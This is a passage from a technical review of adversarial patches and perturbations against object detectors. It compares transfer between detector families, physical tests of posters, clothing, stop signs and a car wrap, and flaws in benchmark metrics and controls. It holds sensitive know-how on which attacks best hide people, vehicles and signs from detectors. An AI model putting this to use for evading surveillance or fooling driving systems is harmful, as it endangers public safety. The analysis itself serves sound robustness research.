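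The ablation shows that results on surrogates can be misleading. The classification loss strengthened the attack on Faster R-CNN, a surrogate, but slightly weakened transfer to the unseen SSD. Removing it raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 29.3 to 34.2 and lowered SSD's from 32.1 to 30.3. Removing the smoothness penalty also lowered SSD's mAP a little, to 31.9, while training without hiding parts of the patch raised it to 33.1. Fixing the weights changed each detector's mAP by less than half a point.

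### Within and beyond the YOLO family

Bayer and colleagues computed ten patches on each of 28 real-time detectors and tested all 280 on every detector. Most of the detectors were versions of YOLO, and the rest belonged to RT-DETR, a family of fast transformer detectors. Patches computed on larger detectors usually transferred better than patches computed on smaller detectors of the same family. The best patches came from the larger versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10. Huang and colleagues' results for the "tiny" detectors fit this pattern of larger detectors producing better patches.

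Patches trained on RT-DETR transferred poorly, but so did patches trained on YOLO-NAS, which belongs to the YOLO family. Patches from most other families also did more damage to RT-DETR and YOLO-NAS than those detectors' own patches did. The two detectors' patches were therefore weak even against the models they were trained on, which suggests poor optimisation. Bayer and colleagues used the same training settings and nearly the same highest-score loss for all detectors, which may suit some of them badly. The experiment therefore does not show that transformer and convolutional detectors rely on different features.

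Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, tested patches on stop signs that should have no effect until a chosen visual condition appears. The condition was either a change to the patch itself or a separate object in the scene. The table gives the success rate for hiding the sign, in percent:

| Surrogate | Target detector | Type of condition | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Change to the patch | 57.5 |
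| YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Change to the patch | 82.5 |
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | Change to the patch | 50.0 |
| YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Change to the patch | 83.9 |
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Separate object | 50.0 |
| YOLOv3 | EfficientDet | Separate object | 26.1 |
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | Separate object | 46.9 |
| YOLOv5 | EfficientDet | Separate object | 30.9 |

The attack was more successful on Faster R-CNN than within the YOLO family, and less successful on EfficientDet, a one-stage detector. Part of the success on Faster R-CNN may not be due to the attack working as intended, because Faster R-CNN already had trouble detecting the sign when the YOLOv3 patch was in its supposedly harmless state, with an mAP of only 52.9. Patches made using Faster R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 47.5% of cases and from YOLOv5 in 36.7%.

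Transfer within the YOLO family can also be weak. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), patches computed on YOLOv2 and placed on cars succeeded on YOLOv3 only 10% to 14% of the time, whether the loss used class scores, objectness or both. They did not transfer to two-stage detectors at all. The YOLOv3 rates are averages across viewing angles, and the attack worked very well from some directions but poorly from the side of the car.

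### From digital images to physical objects

Wu and colleagues tested their patches in the physical world with 630 photographs of people holding posters and 360 of a person wearing printed shirts. They counted an attack as successful if the detector drew no box for the person. Patches that worked well digitally also tended to work well as posters, but all of them lost some effect. The best shirts succeeded about half the time on YOLOv2 and transferred poorly to other detectors. Average precision made the shirts look more effective than the success rate did, because the detectors often drew several partial boxes over the person, which lower average precision even though the detector has found the person.

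The set of vulnerable detectors also changed in the physical tests. FCOS, which was not a surrogate for training any of the patches, was the easiest detector to fool with posters but resisted the shirts well. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because shirts look more like the clothing in its training images than posters do.

To find out why the patches lost strength, Wu and colleagues placed small paper patches on printed photographs and photographed the result. These "paper dolls" fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than the posters, although they involved no fabric or large prints. Wu and colleagues conclude that the camera's processing, pixelation and compression cause most of the loss. But they also suspected that artefacts at the edge of a digitally inserted patch might help the digital attack. The paper dolls lack those artefacts, which could also explain why they were weaker.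 Photographing a print of the complete digital image, with the patch already inserted, would distinguish between the two explanations. Zhu and colleagues photographed such prints, but they show only examples and give no success rates.

Physical results are not always worse than digital ones. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports a success rate of 86.56% for digital images of people, up to 100% for physical tests with a static scene, and 77% for tests with movement. Jiang and colleagues also found that their patches hid a physical sign more often than a simulated one, but mislabelled it less often:

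| Detector | mAP, patch inactive (simulated / physical) | Hidden, % (simulated / physical) | Mislabelled, % (simulated / physical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100.0 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 98.9 | 91.8 / 60.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 95.4 / 83.8 | 91.2 / 96.7 | 75.4 / 58.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100.0 / 93.7 | 90.6 / 96.1 | 85.1 / 69.2 |

The detectors also recognised the physical sign less reliably when the patch was inactive. Poor light, or anything else that makes a sign harder to see, increases the measured success of a hiding attack. The same conditions make mislabelling harder, because the detector must find the sign and give it one particular wrong label. A fair measure of hiding would subtract the misses that occur without an active patch.

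Other physical tests cover a narrow range of conditions. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles, but the greatest distance was 1.5 metres, much closer than most surveillance cameras are to the people they record. Huang and colleagues give one demonstration, in which a patch on a tablet screen hid a person from YOLOv5 and SSD.

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that a car with a patterned wrap had passed a commercial surveillance camera without the software classifying it as a car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) notes that this was a single test and that the video was not yet public. Neither that article nor TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) gives a detection rate or a result for the same car without the wrap. TechSpot also reports that the project's patterns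 defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms its creator tried, but does not specify whether one pattern defeated them all. The system revises its patterns after failed tests against detection software, so success on those 11 would not demonstrate transfer if they were used in that process. Measuring transfer to the camera would require repeated passes with the patterned wrap, an ordinary wrap and no wrap, and a detector that was not used to develop the pattern.

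## How transfer is measured

Papers on transfer use different images, detectors, budgets and definitions of success, so their figures are rarely comparable. Winter and colleagues built a benchmark that runs four attacks on the same PASCAL VOC test images and against the same seven detectors, all trained on COCO. The attacks are OSFD, CAA, EBAD and PhantomSponges, which adds one fixed perturbation to every image to make detectors report objects that do not exist. The benchmark excludes vanishing attacks because no recent one had public code, and patches because their visibility depends on other factors, such as size.

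### Missed objects and wrong labels

A drop in mAP does not reveal what kind of error caused it, so Winter and colleagues add two metrics. They calculate $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ in the same way as mAP but merge all classes into one, so a dog labelled "cat" still counts as found. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly:

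$$\text{CSR}=\frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C}TP_c}{N_{GT}}$$

Here $N_{GT}$ is the number of real objects, and $TP_c$ is the number of objects of class $c$ for which the most confident box with enough overlap has the right label.

Missed objects also lower CSR, although the benchmark paper describes it as "independent of localization failures". Suppose a detector normally finds and labels all ten dogs in the test images. One attack hides five dogs. Another leaves every box in place but changes five labels to "cat". A third leaves the correct detections alone and adds ten false "dog" boxes with higher confidence.

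| Attack | mAP | $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ | CSR | Correct labels among dogs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five dogs hidden | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Five dogs relabelled | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten false dogs added | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CSR is 0.5 whether the attack hides five dogs or relabels them, because a dog that the detector misses can't have the right label. $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ distinguishes the two attacks, so the benchmark's metrics are more informative together than separately. Only the last column, which is not part of the benchmark, measures classification alone.

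For example, EBAD lowered YOLOv3's $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ from 79.6 to 64.1 and its CSR from 85.8 to 42.0, which suggests that it mostly changed labels. OSFD lowered $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ to 5.2 but CSR only to 25.6. YOLOv3 still found and correctly labelled about a quarter of the objects, so missed objects alone could not have reduced $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ to 5.2. Many false boxes must have ranked above the correct ones, which is consistent with the false detections in Ding and colleagues' example images.

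The published table of these two metrics contains an error. The rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical on clean images and under every attack. The figures probably belong to FCOS, because the listed clean-image $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ of 81.6 is lower than Mask R-CNN's mAP of 86.9, while every other detector has a higher $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ than mAP on clean images. The separate mAP table does not have this problem, so it is the better basis for comparing detectors.

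### The size and visibility of a perturbation

Two attacks with the same $\epsilon$ can change an image by very different amounts. In EBAD, $\epsilon$ limits the total change to any pixel value. In CAA, it limits only the change per step, so with $\epsilon=10$ the largest total change averaged 43.5. OSFD with $\epsilon=5$ produced a largest change of 7. Winter and colleagues therefore measured the finished images:

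| Attack | $\epsilon$ | Largest change | L2 norm | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD, from Faster R-CNN | 5 | 7 | 7,708 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| OSFD, from YOLOv3 | 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges | 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
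| EBAD | 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. LPIPS runs both images through an image classifier and measures the distance between their features. This distance matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. In the benchmark, perturbations with an LPIPS below 0.2 were hard to see, while those above 0.3 left visible artefacts. These thresholds are informal observations, and LPIPS varied considerably from image to image.

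OSFD has the smallest L-infinity norm in the table, but its LPIPS on YOLOv3 is nearly twice that of EBAD with $\epsilon=10$. (The paper gives OSFD's value as both 0.19 and 0.20.) Winter and colleagues conclude that the L-infinity norm is a poor measure of how visible a perturbation is.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because OSFD works on a resized image. The benchmark measures OSFD's largest change at that size, but it measures L2 norm, SSIM and LPIPS after resizing the image back. PASCAL VOC images are at most 500 pixels on each side, so they have at most 750,000 pixel values. Changing every value by 7 would give an L2 norm of $7\sqrt{750{,}000}$, or about 6,060, well below the measured 8,256. Resizing must therefore account for part of the difference between the images. Resizing an unaltered image in the same way would show how much. LPIPS may also exaggerate OSFD's visibility because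 it measures distances between a classifier's features, and OSFD is designed to distort the features of a backbone pretrained on image classification.

Computing time is another cost. On the same graphics card, EBAD took an average of 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84.

### Transfer between the seven detectors

The table shows what percentage of its clean mAP each detector lost, with results on surrogates in bold. CAA and EBAD both used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, with $\epsilon=30$. EBAD normally queries the target detector to adjust the surrogates' weights, but here it queried YOLOv3 instead, so its other results measure pure transfer.

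| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD, from YOLOv3 | OSFD, from Faster R-CNN | OSFD, from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 75.8 | **92.1** | **74.5** | **91.3** | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | **95.7** | **72.5** | 90.7 | **95.7** | 89.8 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
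| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | **99.4** |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

OSFD perturbations computed on YOLOv3 lowered mAP by 84% to 93% on six detectors, including YOLOv3 itself, but by only 27.3% on DINO. OSFD outperformed EBAD with a perturbation that was smaller by every measure. But comparing the two by mAP favors OSFD, because OSFD aims to cause any error, while EBAD tries to make the detector give objects a particular label.

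Winter and colleagues' results are inconclusive on whether EBAD transfers better than CAA, although they write that it does. EBAD was ahead by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points on Mask R-CNN, YOLOX and DINO, while CAA was ahead on FCOS and DETR. EBAD's perturbations were also more visible, with an LPIPS of 0.40 compared with 0.31 for CAA.

### Do transformers resist transfer?

Only the results for DINO support the benchmark's main conclusion that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer-based detectors. Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone (Swin-T), lost 85.5% of its mAP to the attack from YOLOv3, about as much as the convolutional YOLOX. DETR, which has a transformer encoder and decoder, lost 89.5%.

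DINO's head alone is unlikely to explain the benchmark result. In Pandey and colleagues' tests of AugTrans, a DINO with a ResNet backbone lost most of its accuracy to perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN. The DINO in the benchmark has a Swin-L backbone, which has about seven times as many parameters as Swin-T and is usually pretrained on a larger image dataset. Its training recipe also differs from those of the other detectors. Size, pretraining and training recipe could each be the cause, alone or in combination with the transformer design. Testing DINO with both Swin-T and Swin-L, or with one backbone and several kinds of pretraining, would help separate these causes.

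DINO also had the highest accuracy on clean images, and a more accurate detector may simply have more room for error. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a measure that takes this into account, called effective robustness:

$$\rho=\text{mAP}_{\text{attacked}}-\beta(\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}})$$

The function $\beta$, fitted to results from many detectors, predicts a detector's mAP under attack from its clean mAP. Seven detectors are too few to estimate $\beta$ well, but clean accuracy clearly does not fully explain mAP under attack. YOLOX was almost as accurate as DINO on clean images, yet OSFD attacks generated on YOLOv3 lowered YOLOX's mAP to about 14 and DINO's only to about 65.

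Transfer also depends on the surrogate. OSFD removed 40.2% of DINO's mAP when the surrogate was Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is a smaller version of DINO's, and 15.4% when it was Faster R-CNN. No surrogate was closer to DINO than Mask R-CNN. The white-box results for AFOG showed that a DINO with Swin-L is not robust in general.

Transfer can also be weak in the opposite direction. Jayasundara and colleagues describe earlier work in which perturbations transferred well between DETR variants but much less well to Faster R-CNN. A mismatch between surrogate and target explains this more easily than transformers being harder to fool.

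Attacks that allow larger changes may transfer better to DINO. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) optimises a visible 3D object to fool two detectors at once, one that uses only camera images and one that combines several sensors. When DINO replaced YOLOv10x, the original camera detector, the object still fooled both detectors in 53.7% of cases without further optimisation. This task differs from adding a small perturbation to an image, so the figure is not comparable with those in the table above.

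### Different implementations of the same attack

Winter and colleagues left TOG out of their benchmark because its perturbations did not transfer even between two implementations of YOLOv3. With the version of TOG that aims for any error, mAP was 1.88 on the implementation used to compute the perturbations, but 59.47 on the other. The table compares these results with other tests of TOG on YOLOv3. In every row except the third, the attack had full access to the detector.

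| Test | Clean | Any error | Fabrication | Vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, PASCAL VOC | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Winter and colleagues, PASCAL VOC | 78.72 | 1.88 | 37.09 | 17.22 |
| Winter and colleagues, transfer to another YOLOv3 | 75.84 | 59.47 | 68.15 | 66.87 |
| Chow and colleagues, COCO | 54.16 | 3.52 | 1.46 | 0.41 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, COCO | 52.80 | 21.70 | 38.30 | 32.10 |

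The two versions of YOLOv3 probably also had different training data, because Chow and colleagues trained theirs on PASCAL VOC and the benchmark's detectors were trained on COCO. Software differences alone may therefore not explain the failure.

The results with full access vary almost as much. The vanishing attack on COCO left an mAP of 0.41 in one study and 32.10 in another, although both used ten steps and the weaker attack had the larger budget. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG for different software and warn that their results may differ from the original ones. A reimplemented attack may transfer poorly because it is weak even on its surrogate. Reporting its effect on the surrogate under the same conditions would reveal this.

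### Changes in image size

AFOG, the other attack that the benchmark leaves out, works on a resized copy of the image. With a budget of 30, it lowered DETR's mAP to 13.23 at that size. When Winter and colleagues resized the altered images back to their original dimensions, the mAP rose to 66.56, compared with 80.3 on clean images. They concluded that the perturbations were too brittle to transfer well.

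This experiment tests whether a perturbation survives resizing, not whether it works on a different detector. AFOG's perturbations did transfer between DETR and DINO in the comparison with the encoder-attention attack described above. OSFD also works on resized images, and a fair comparison would resize both attacks' images in the same way before measuring mAP.

Chow and colleagues measured the effect of resizing separately. They computed perturbations for Faster R-CNN at one image size and tested them on the same detector at others. The table gives the mAP for square images of different widths:

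| Attack | Computed at | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.3 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| TOG | 600 | 50.2 | 29.5 | 15.1 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| UEA | 300 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 16.3 | 17.3 |
| RAP | 600 | 58.5 | 54.3 | 57.0 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 50.1 |
| DAG | 600 | 62.9 | 59.8 | 46.6 | 2.8 | 31.0 | 13.8 |

RAP lost most of its effect when the image width grew from 600 to 700 pixels, even though the detector stayed the same. So if RAP fails on a detector with a different input size, the failure is weak evidence about whether the two detectors use the same features. Testing the attack on the surrogate at the target detector's input size would show how much of its effect remains after the size change.

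Image size explains only part of TOG's poor transfer to YOLOv3, as with SSD. At 400 pixels, close to YOLOv3's usual 416, TOG still lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 29.5 but lowered YOLOv3's only from 83.4 to 79.5.

TOG and UEA survived resizing better than RAP and DAG, but their perturbations were also much larger in L2 norm. Shrinking an image generally damaged a perturbation more than enlarging the image did, because shrinking discards fine detail. Chow and colleagues resized images by copying the nearest pixel because this preserved perturbations best. The smoother resizing methods that many detectors use could weaken perturbations more.

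### What counts as success

Attack success rates are even harder to compare than mAP. Chow and colleagues define a separate rate for each outcome:

- **Vanishing:** the share of originally detected objects that no box in the altered image overlaps sufficiently.
- **Fabrication:** the share of images in which the detector reports more objects than before.
- **Mislabelling:** the share of originally detected objects that keep a box in the same place but receive the chosen label.

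Suppose a detector normally finds a dog and a sofa, and under attack it reports only a "cat" where the dog is. The vanishing rate is 50%, because no box covers the sofa. The fabrication rate is 0%, because the detector reports fewer objects than before. If the attacker wanted both objects to become cats, the mislabelling rate is 50%. CAA and EBAD count success per image, so they would score the attack 100% if the goal was to turn the dog into a "cat", and 0% if the goal was to turn it into a "boat".

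Fabrication can also go uncounted. If an attack hides both objects in an image and creates one false chair, the number of boxes falls from two to one, so the image does not count as a successful fabrication.

An attack's measured success rate can be much higher if any wrong label counts, rather than only the label the attacker chose. When Chow and colleagues used TOG to give objects the label to which the detector gave the lowest probability, less than 80% of objects received that label, but nearly 100% received some wrong label. Success also depends on the confidence threshold. Winter and colleagues note that for ASC, an attack that alters pixels around an object's outline, an object counts as detected only if its confidence exceeds a threshold that differs between detectors. If an attack lowers the confidence for a dog from 0.6 to 0.4, it succeeds with a threshold of 0.5 but fails with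 a threshold of 0.3.

For these reasons, Nguyen and colleagues report the percentage drop in mAP instead of success rates. This measure still depends on which objects the test images contain. In one of their tests, EBAD lowered the accuracy of Grounding DINO, a detector trained on both images and text, by 11.9% for small objects but only 1.5% for large ones. The same attack can therefore look stronger on a dataset with more small objects.

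### Random noise

Some of an attack's effect may come from degrading the image, not from its particular pattern. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by adding random noise with the same L-infinity limit as EBAD, 10 out of 255. The table gives the percentage drop in mAP on COCO for detectors that were not surrogates:

| Target detector | Backbone | Noise | EBAD, two surrogates | EBAD, four surrogates |
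|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| RTMDet-L | – | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| GLIP | Swin-L | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

With two surrogates, EBAD reduced Faster R-CNN's accuracy almost three times as much as noise did. On Grounding DINO, the accuracy loss from noise was more than half as large as the loss from EBAD. The newer detectors also lost less accuracy to noise, so part of their apparent resistance to attacks may be a general tolerance of degraded images.

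In another of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, EBAD used one surrogate at a time. DETR's mAP fell by 7.2% to 8.8% whichever of seven detectors served as the surrogate, including DETR itself. Noise alone lowered DETR's mAP by 5.5% in the larger test, so most of the effect may have nothing to do with the surrogate. The similar drops are therefore weak evidence that perturbations made on other detectors work as well against DETR as those made on DETR itself.

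The lack of such a control limits what one can learn from a study of patches in noisy images. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, took patches originally optimised on three image classifiers and tested them on object detectors, with and without added noise. The table gives the mAP on COCO:

| Detector | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 |
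| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 |

Kumar and Agarwal conclude that the combination of patch and noise transfers from classifiers to detectors, but they do not report the detectors' mAP with noise alone. If noise alone lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 24, the patch would account for only about 3 of the 16 points lost, the same as it does without noise. If noise alone lowered it to 33, the patch and noise together would do far more damage than their separate effects added together. The drop of about 3 points from the patch alone may also come simply from covering part of the image, which any sticker of the same size would do.

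### Random patterns

A suitable control for a visible pattern is a similar-looking pattern that has not been optimised. Wu and colleagues' plain grey patch lowered average precision considerably, but it controlled only for covering part of a person, not for adding colours and edges.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) includes a closer control. It describes patterns made of coloured cells, each containing the pixels closest to one of 256 points. The attack moves the points but cannot change the palette. The control patterns use the same palette and number of cells, with the points placed at random. The table gives the average precision of YOLOv10b, the surrogate, for people. The ranges cover five palettes:

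| Test images | Placement | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Square on the person | 0.45 | 0.39–0.42 |
| 3DPeople, simulated | All clothing | 0.59–0.70 | 0.26–0.29 |
| 3DPeople, new backgrounds | All clothing | 0.86–0.89 | 0.38–0.51 |

On COCO, optimising the square's pattern lowered average precision by only 0.02 to 0.06 more than a random pattern did. Without the random pattern as a control, readers might attribute the square's whole effect to the attack. Optimisation made a much larger difference on simulated clothing.

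The control with random patterns also shows that, for one palette, optimisation helped about as much on new backgrounds as on the original ones. Average precision rose from 0.26 to 0.51 with the optimised patterns and from 0.61 to 0.86 with random ones, so the benefit of optimisation stayed at about 0.35. Without the control, the first rise would suggest that the attack had become much weaker. The new backgrounds made people easier to detect whatever they wore, perhaps because cutting the people out of the original images left visible edges.

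Optimised patterns recoloured with a different palette performed about as badly as random ones. The arrangement of the cells was therefore not enough to fool the detector without the colours it was optimised for.

The patterns also lowered average precision on other versions of YOLO, from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, by an average of 0.37 compared with random patterns. The drop ranged from 0.18 on YOLOv9e to 0.51 on YOLOv10s. These absolute differences are difficult to compare, because the smallest detectors in each family scored about 0.20 lower than the largest even with random patterns. For example, a drop of 0.30 is a 38% loss for a detector that starts at 0.80 but a 50% loss for one that starts at 0.60.

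Attacks that search by trial and error need to be compared with random changes, since those will sometimes succeed too. *Agent-OBJ* compares its method with unguided edits to the 3D object, which fooled both detectors in 13.9% of cases at the largest of three query budgets.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which does not study object detectors, proposes several stricter tests of transfer. One limits the perturbation to 4 out of 255, so that visible damage to the image is less likely to cause errors. Another allows 16 out of 255 but requires the model to give a particular wrong answer, which general degradation is unlikely to produce. Combining both requirements was too strict to be useful, because most attacks then had success rates near zero. The tests also include only inputs that every model handled correctly before the attack. For detectors, one could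 apply the same rule to individual objects, and count a missed dog as a success only if every detector in the comparison had found it in the clean image.

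## Why perturbations transfer between some detectors and not others

The same attack can transfer almost completely between some detectors and hardly at all between others, as Xie and colleagues found with DAG. The table gives the mAP of several target detectors on PASCAL VOC, with each detector's backbone and the years of its training images. All are versions of Faster R-CNN except the last target, R-FCN.

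| Surrogate | Target detector | No attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | ZFNet, 2007 | 58.70 | 13.14 |
| ZFNet, 2007 | ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 22.15 |
| ZFNet, 2012 | ZFNet, 2007 | 58.70 | 30.41 |
| VGG16, 2007 | VGG16, 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 48.05 |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | VGG16, 2007 | 69.14 | 64.61 |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | R-FCN with ResNet-50, 2007 and 2012 | 76.40 | 72.29 |

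The target lost between a third and three quarters of its mAP when the surrogate had the same backbone architecture, but less than a tenth when the backbone was different. Training images had a smaller effect. Attacks made with the surrogate in the first row, which was trained on all of the target's training images, reduced the target's mAP to 13.14. Attacks made with the surrogate in the third row, which was trained on none of them, reduced it to 30.41. The third-row surrogate also had fewer training images, which may explain some of this difference.

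Transfer between two detectors can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) optimised clothing patterns that hide pedestrians from raised cameras. Patterns computed on Deformable DETR hid people from YOLO detectors about 74% of the time. Patterns computed on YOLO detectors hid people from Deformable DETR 16% to 62% of the time, depending on the YOLO version, and from Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time.

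Perturbations also seem to transfer better between detectors of the same family. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, report that perturbations transfer well among four versions of DETR but poorly to Faster R-CNN. Their transfer rate is the drop in the target's average precision divided by the drop in the surrogate's. The table shows COCO results for perturbations computed on DETR with ResNet-50. The last column multiplies the surrogate's drop by the transfer rate to Faster R-CNN.

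| Attack | Surrogate's loss | Rate to DETR, ResNet-101 | Rate to Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.127 | 71.8% | 66.9% | 0.085 |
| Multi-step | 0.325 | 106.2% | 54.8% | 0.178 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.315 | 89.5% | 66.7% | 0.210 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that succeeds, instead of using a fixed budget. In tests by Nazeri and colleagues, the one-step attack did less than half as much damage to Faster R-CNN as either of the other two attacks. They conclude that it transfers best to that detector, but its transfer rate is high mainly because it does little damage to its own surrogate.

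"Poorly" also overstates how hard it is for attacks to transfer between the families. With these three attacks on COCO, Faster R-CNN lost at least half as much average precision as the DETR surrogates did, a transfer rate of at least 50%. A fourth attack, which Nazeri and colleagues designed for DETR, had a rate of 43.5%. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, the first three attacks had rates of 72% to 106%. Also on KITTI, the one-step attack from DETR with ResNet-50 transferred better to Faster R-CNN (84%) than to any other version of DETR (60% to 78%). Nazeri and colleagues did not test transfer from Faster R-CNN to DETR.

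### Shared backbones

The simplest explanation is that detectors with similar backbones compute similar features, so a perturbation that corrupts one detector's features also corrupts the other's. If this is right, a shared backbone should matter more for transfer than a shared head or even a shared task.

Xie and colleagues could test this because DAG also works on segmentation networks. Perturbations computed on a segmentation network with a VGG16 backbone lowered the score of Faster R-CNN with VGG16 from 68.88 to 56.33. Those computed on Faster R-CNN with ZFNet, which shares the target's task and type of head, lowered it only to 66.63. Xie and colleagues also attacked two versions of DeepLab, another segmentation network. Perturbations from the same type of VGG16 segmentation network lowered the VGG16 version's score from 70.72 to 45.16, but the ResNet-101 version's only from 76.11 to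 73.98.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports a larger comparison of six object detectors and five instance segmentation models, all fine-tuned on the same driving dataset. Each attack took 40 steps with a budget of 16 out of 255. The table gives the mAP of seven of the models under attacks generated on four surrogates, with results on the surrogates themselves in bold. Mask R-CNN and Mask2Former perform segmentation.

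| Target | No attack | RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | Mask2Former, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | **0.0** | 2.2 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.3 | **0.2** | 18.4 | 24.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 13.4 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 29.2 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 17.9 | 24.3 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 24.8 |
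| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 11.5 | 17.0 | **1.5** | 22.4 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 21.0 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 7.1 | **2.8** |

Perturbations generated on RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone removed 97% of the mAP of Mask R-CNN, which has the same backbone but a different head and task. They removed only 75% of the mAP of a RetinaNet with the transformer backbone PVT, even though the head and task were the same. The deeper ResNet-101 was almost as vulnerable as ResNet-50. OSFD's strong transfer among detectors with ResNet backbones fits this pattern of better transfer between similar backbones.

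Sharing a Swin-T backbone probably helped perturbations transfer from Mask2Former to Faster R-CNN with Swin-T, even though Mask2Former was the worst of the ten surrogates for attacking that detector. Its perturbations removed 30% of the detector's mAP, compared with 17% to 20% for the other five object detectors. Mask2Former was also the worst surrogate for every other target, so its low rank reflects how weak its perturbations were in general. Comparisons of surrogates can mislead unless they account for such differences in overall strength.

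The perturbations caused different errors in models that shared a backbone. An attack on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 produced many more false objects, especially riders and motorcycles, on that detector than on Mask R-CNN. One would expect this if the perturbation damages features that both models use and each head processes the damaged features differently.

Detectors with the same backbone architecture often also share pretraining images and starting parameters, and none of these experiments varied the three factors separately.

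### Separating backbone, pretraining and training data

The clearest attempt to separate these factors used image classifiers, not object detectors. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 deepfake detectors that label a whole image of a face as real or manipulated and output no boxes.

The 60 networks cover every combination of six backbones (three convolutional, three transformer), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or a face recognition dataset) and five sets of training images. Four of the training sets each contain one kind of manipulation, such as swapped faces, and the fifth contains all four. Mamede and colleagues attacked 2,000 manipulated images on each network with a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255, then tested the perturbed images on the other 59, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and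 target.

With so many pairs of surrogates and targets, Mamede and colleagues could vary one factor and keep the others fixed. To measure the effect of a shared backbone, for example, they could take only surrogates with ImageNet pretraining that learned from swapped faces, and only targets with face recognition pretraining that learned from edited faces. Six of these pairs have the same backbone and thirty do not. The difference between the two average success rates can't come from pretraining or training data, because these are the same in both groups. They repeated this for every combination of the other factors and averaged the differences.

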